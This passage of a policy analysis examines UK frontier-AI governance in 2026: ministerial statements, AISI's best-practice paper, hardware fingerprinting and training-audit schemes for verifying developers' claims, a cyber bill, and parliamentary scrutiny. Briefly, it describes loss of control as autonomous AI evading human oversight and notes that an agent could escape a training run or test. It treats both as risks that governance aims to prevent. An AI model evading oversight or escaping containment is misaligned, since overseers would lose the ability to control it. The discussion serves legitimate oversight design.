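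In 2026, AISI employed more than 100 technical specialists, but Parliament had not passed a frontier AI law for them to enforce. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the government would not "look to law alone". He did not say which law was necessary or what evidence it would ask developers to provide.

Narayan gave developers more specific advice, asking them to take their scientists' warnings seriously, investigate anything unexpected that a system does, and hold the system back if they "cannot adequately control the risks" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). This resembles the promise companies made at the Seoul summit and makes developers responsible for stopping a release. However, Narayan was making an appeal, and he left companies to decide what counts as adequate control, so a developer could follow his advice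 by relying on tests, monitoring or a formal guarantee.

The written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories belonging to 18 government departments. It announced an urgent extension of this work and said the government was also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

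The pilots found and repaired flaws, a method that Ammann, the director of Safeguarded AI, wanted to supplement with proof. A count of repaired flaws doesn't show how many remain. The government owned the software, so it could have asked for formal verification of its most sensitive systems without passing a law. Narayan did not propose this in the statement, although it would still be possible if the pilots were extended.

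### What Narayan meant by verification

The written statement includes a short passage headed "Verification". Narayan said that, as AI systems improve, reducing their risks may come to depend on independent checks of "important claims about their development and operation". He added that Britain had a rich history of hardware innovation and that the government would explore how that expertise could help.

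The Cabinet Office described the field slightly differently, as checking claims about how AI systems "have been developed, tested and assessed". It made clear that the checks could cover a company's safety tests, but did not mention how the systems operate. It promised more details of government support "in the coming months".

Both descriptions are about verifying a company's claims about how it built, tested or runs a system. Formal verification instead checks whether the system meets a mathematical specification. A company with an unsafe model could pass the first kind of check if it had reported the model's dangers honestly.

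Neither Narayan nor the Cabinet Office explained how the hardware would work. One possible check would establish whether a company's customers are using the same model that AISI tested:

1. AISI computes a fingerprint of the model it tests. This is a short string of digits that will almost certainly change if anybody alters the model.
2. The company runs its service on processors that each contain a secret key, which the company cannot read or copy.
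3. When a processor loads a model, it computes the model's fingerprint and signs the result with the key.
4. An inspector checks the signature, then compares the two fingerprints.

The inspector is looking for this result:

fingerprint(model in service) = fingerprint(model tested)

If the fingerprints match, the company has not replaced the tested model with another on that processor. This conclusion holds only if nobody has extracted the key and the inspector knows about all the processors the company uses. Britain's hardware engineers could help with both problems. A match would not show that the model is safe, or that the company has kept the same safeguards around it.

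Checking a claim about training is harder because the inspector has to establish what happened in the past. Suppose a company says it trained a model only on an approved set of documents. It could save copies of the model throughout training, along with a record of the documents used between each copy and the next. The company would give the inspector fingerprints of these records before learning which parts the inspector would examine, so that it could not alter them afterwards. The inspector would then repeat some randomly chosen stretches of training to check whether training on the recorded documents turns one copy into the next.

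If the company falsified a fraction f of many stretches, and the inspector can recognise a false stretch by repeating it, the probability of catching at least one in k random checks is about:

P [ caught ] = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of the stretches were falsified, 60 checks would catch the company about 95 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent were falsified, 60 checks would catch it about 45 per cent of the time, and the inspector would need about 300 to reach 95 per cent. Repeating even a small part of a frontier training run would take expensive hardware, and small differences between processors can change the results slightly. The method would also miss any training that the company left out of its records.

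Both kinds of verification can use mathematical proof. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a computer carried out a particular calculation without revealing the data that went into it. Such a proof could support a company's claim that it ran a safety test, even if the test found that the model was dangerous. Engineers could also formally verify the small program that computes and signs fingerprints inside a processor, but the guarantee would cover only this inspection equipment, not the AI model.

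Conversely, a legal requirement for formal guarantees would need some way to verify claims. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann left open how a regulator could know that a proof applies to the product on sale. The fingerprint check is one possible answer, so the hardware that Narayan wanted to explore could remove an obstacle to requiring proofs, even if he had no such requirement in mind.

Governments also have reason to be interested in verification technologies as a way to enable agreements between parties that distrust each other. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe this use in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals for the United States. If two countries agreed to limit the training of more powerful models, each would want to check that the other was complying. In 2024, Dalrymple suggested a similar use for formal proofs, in which developers might exchange certificates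 of compliance with international norms. His certificates would have covered how an AI system behaves, but an agreement to limit training could work even if nobody could prove anything about behaviour.

Narayan had promised only to explore the subject. He did not announce a requirement for developers to let others check their claims, so even this kind of verification was not yet a planned compliance standard.

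### AISI's paper on best practice

On the afternoon of Narayan's speech, AISI published its view of the technical practices frontier developers most urgently needed. It argued that AI capabilities had outpaced several methods companies used to manage risk, and that risks were now appearing earlier, while developers were still building their systems.

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted a proof before a system was deployed, but an agent that escapes from a training run or a test can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it. A rule that applied only at release would miss this danger, so developers would also need guarantees about the environment where they build and test the system.

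The AI Security Institute hoped to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". Here "formal" means officially adopted, so such a standard may contain no mathematics. AISI also wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", so any technique it recommended in the paper would be voluntary guidance.

That disclaimer is the most direct official statement of the period about what AISI wanted from developers, but it is limited evidence of what ministers wanted. AISI had no power to mandate anything, so the disclaimer partly described its legal position. AISI also relied on companies' goodwill for access to their models, which gave it a reason to sound cooperative. A minister could later turn AISI's recommendations into legal requirements without contradicting the paper.

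Best practice can also gradually become compulsory. Someone had warned NATS of this before it offered formal proofs to the aviation regulator. AISI described a process in which developers adopt a practice and a technical standard follows from it, and left any legal requirement to others.

AISI had already started on the international version of this work. It expected to publish proposed technical standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

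### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government already had one relevant bill before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had reached the House of Lords by October. The bill aims to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan said ministers were considering how to strengthen these protections against AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of control, which the Cabinet Office defined as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight.

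He gave three examples: identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and making sure people understand AI incidents well enough to learn from them. Ministers would discuss proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". This suggests the new duties would fall mainly on the organisations running essential services. A hospital or an electricity company would have to manage the risks of the AI it used, while the developer of the underlying model might have no new duty.

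Suppose the grid controller orders a city disconnected to keep the frequency steady, and an engineer cancels the order in time. A reporting rule would require the grid operator to report this near miss to the authorities. The controller's developer would not have to report it unless the government extended the rule to suppliers.

Reports like this would nevertheless give anyone trying to produce a formal guarantee information they cannot get from a proof. The near miss exposes a gap in a specification that limits only frequency. Reports from many operators could also show how often the grid behaves differently from its mathematical model, which would help engineers estimate ε, the chance at each step that the model is wrong.

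Narayan's second example offers a more direct route to a requirement. An operator with a legal duty to reduce AI-driven risk might ask its supplier for a formal guarantee, and a regulator might come to expect one, as the nuclear inspectorate did at Sizewell B. This would depend on how the regulator judged the particular system. Nothing in Narayan's statement shows that ministers wanted regulators to expect such guarantees, and an operator could meet the same duty with tests, backup equipment or a decision not to use AI.

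### MPs ask for evidence before release

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI on 13 October, the day after Narayan's announcements. It heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, and then from representatives of four large AI companies (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee said it would also assess the protections proposed under the cyber bill.

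The committee published its first report on 18 November. It found that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance", more than two years after King Charles had announced that the government would seek to legislate. It identified ten gaps, including that AISI had no legal powers to obtain models, that incident reporting was not compulsory and that no power existed to stop a release.

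One of these gaps is the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". Despite the word "proof", the committee seems to have meant safety evidence in general rather than formal guarantees, since it titled the chapter on the subject "Pre-release safety evidence". It listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims as a separate gap, so MPs were evidently distinguishing between confirming what a company said and obtaining evidence that its model was safe.

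They also pointed out that nobody had defined acceptable harms or set thresholds for risk. The committee thought the government should make these decisions and be accountable to Parliament for them. At the Seoul summit, companies had agreed to set their own thresholds. A public decision on acceptable risk would provide the limit that a formal guarantee needs, and regulators would need the same decision to judge test results.

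The committee suggested that a legal duty on developers to prevent harm might be one of five approaches used together. Like the goal-based defence standards, such a duty could let developers choose what evidence to provide. It would be difficult to enforce because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are hard to control after release.

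The committee does not speak for the government or AISI. The government has two months, by convention, to reply to a select committee report, so ministers did not have to answer this one before January 2027.

### Burnham's four areas for agreement

On 30 November, Burnham gave the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other parliamentary committees, a stronger warning than Narayan's. He read from a letter in which AISI said it believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He also disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

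The Cyprus Mail reported that, before the hearing, Burnham had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI developed. He told MPs that he had at first needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet but was now "extremely relieved" that he had. He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

According to LBC, he wanted international agreement in four areas. First, AI should do what humans want, and its users should be able to tell when it has gone wrong. Second, developers should inform governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. Fourth, the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

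The first of these areas comes closest to the aim of guaranteed-safe AI. But researchers find "what humans want" the hardest part to write as a specification, and Burnham did not ask for a proof that a system would do it. The third area is closer to verifying claims, since experts could check how a company manages risk by reading its records, interviewing its staff and repeating its tests.

It is also unclear how binding Burnham meant these principles to be. IBTimes UK described the second as "requiring" developers to be transparent, while in LBC's version they "should" be. IBTimes UK added that he had asked companies to be transparent and had offered AISI's help in evaluating their models, which suggests that he was still relying on cooperation while he sought an international agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more detailed suggestions for legislation in a November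 essay, proposing that laws cover risk assessments, testing, auditing, independent evaluators and the pace of development. IBTimes UK's summary of his proposals does not include formal guarantees.

Burnham hoped that G20 leaders would sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). President Trump had already dismissed the need for international guardrails, so Burnham could not count on support from the United States, where most of the leading Western developers are based. The timing is also awkward for anyone who wants the compact to include formal guarantees, because ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects are due to finish at the end of the same month and negotiators will have to settle most of the text before they see the final results.
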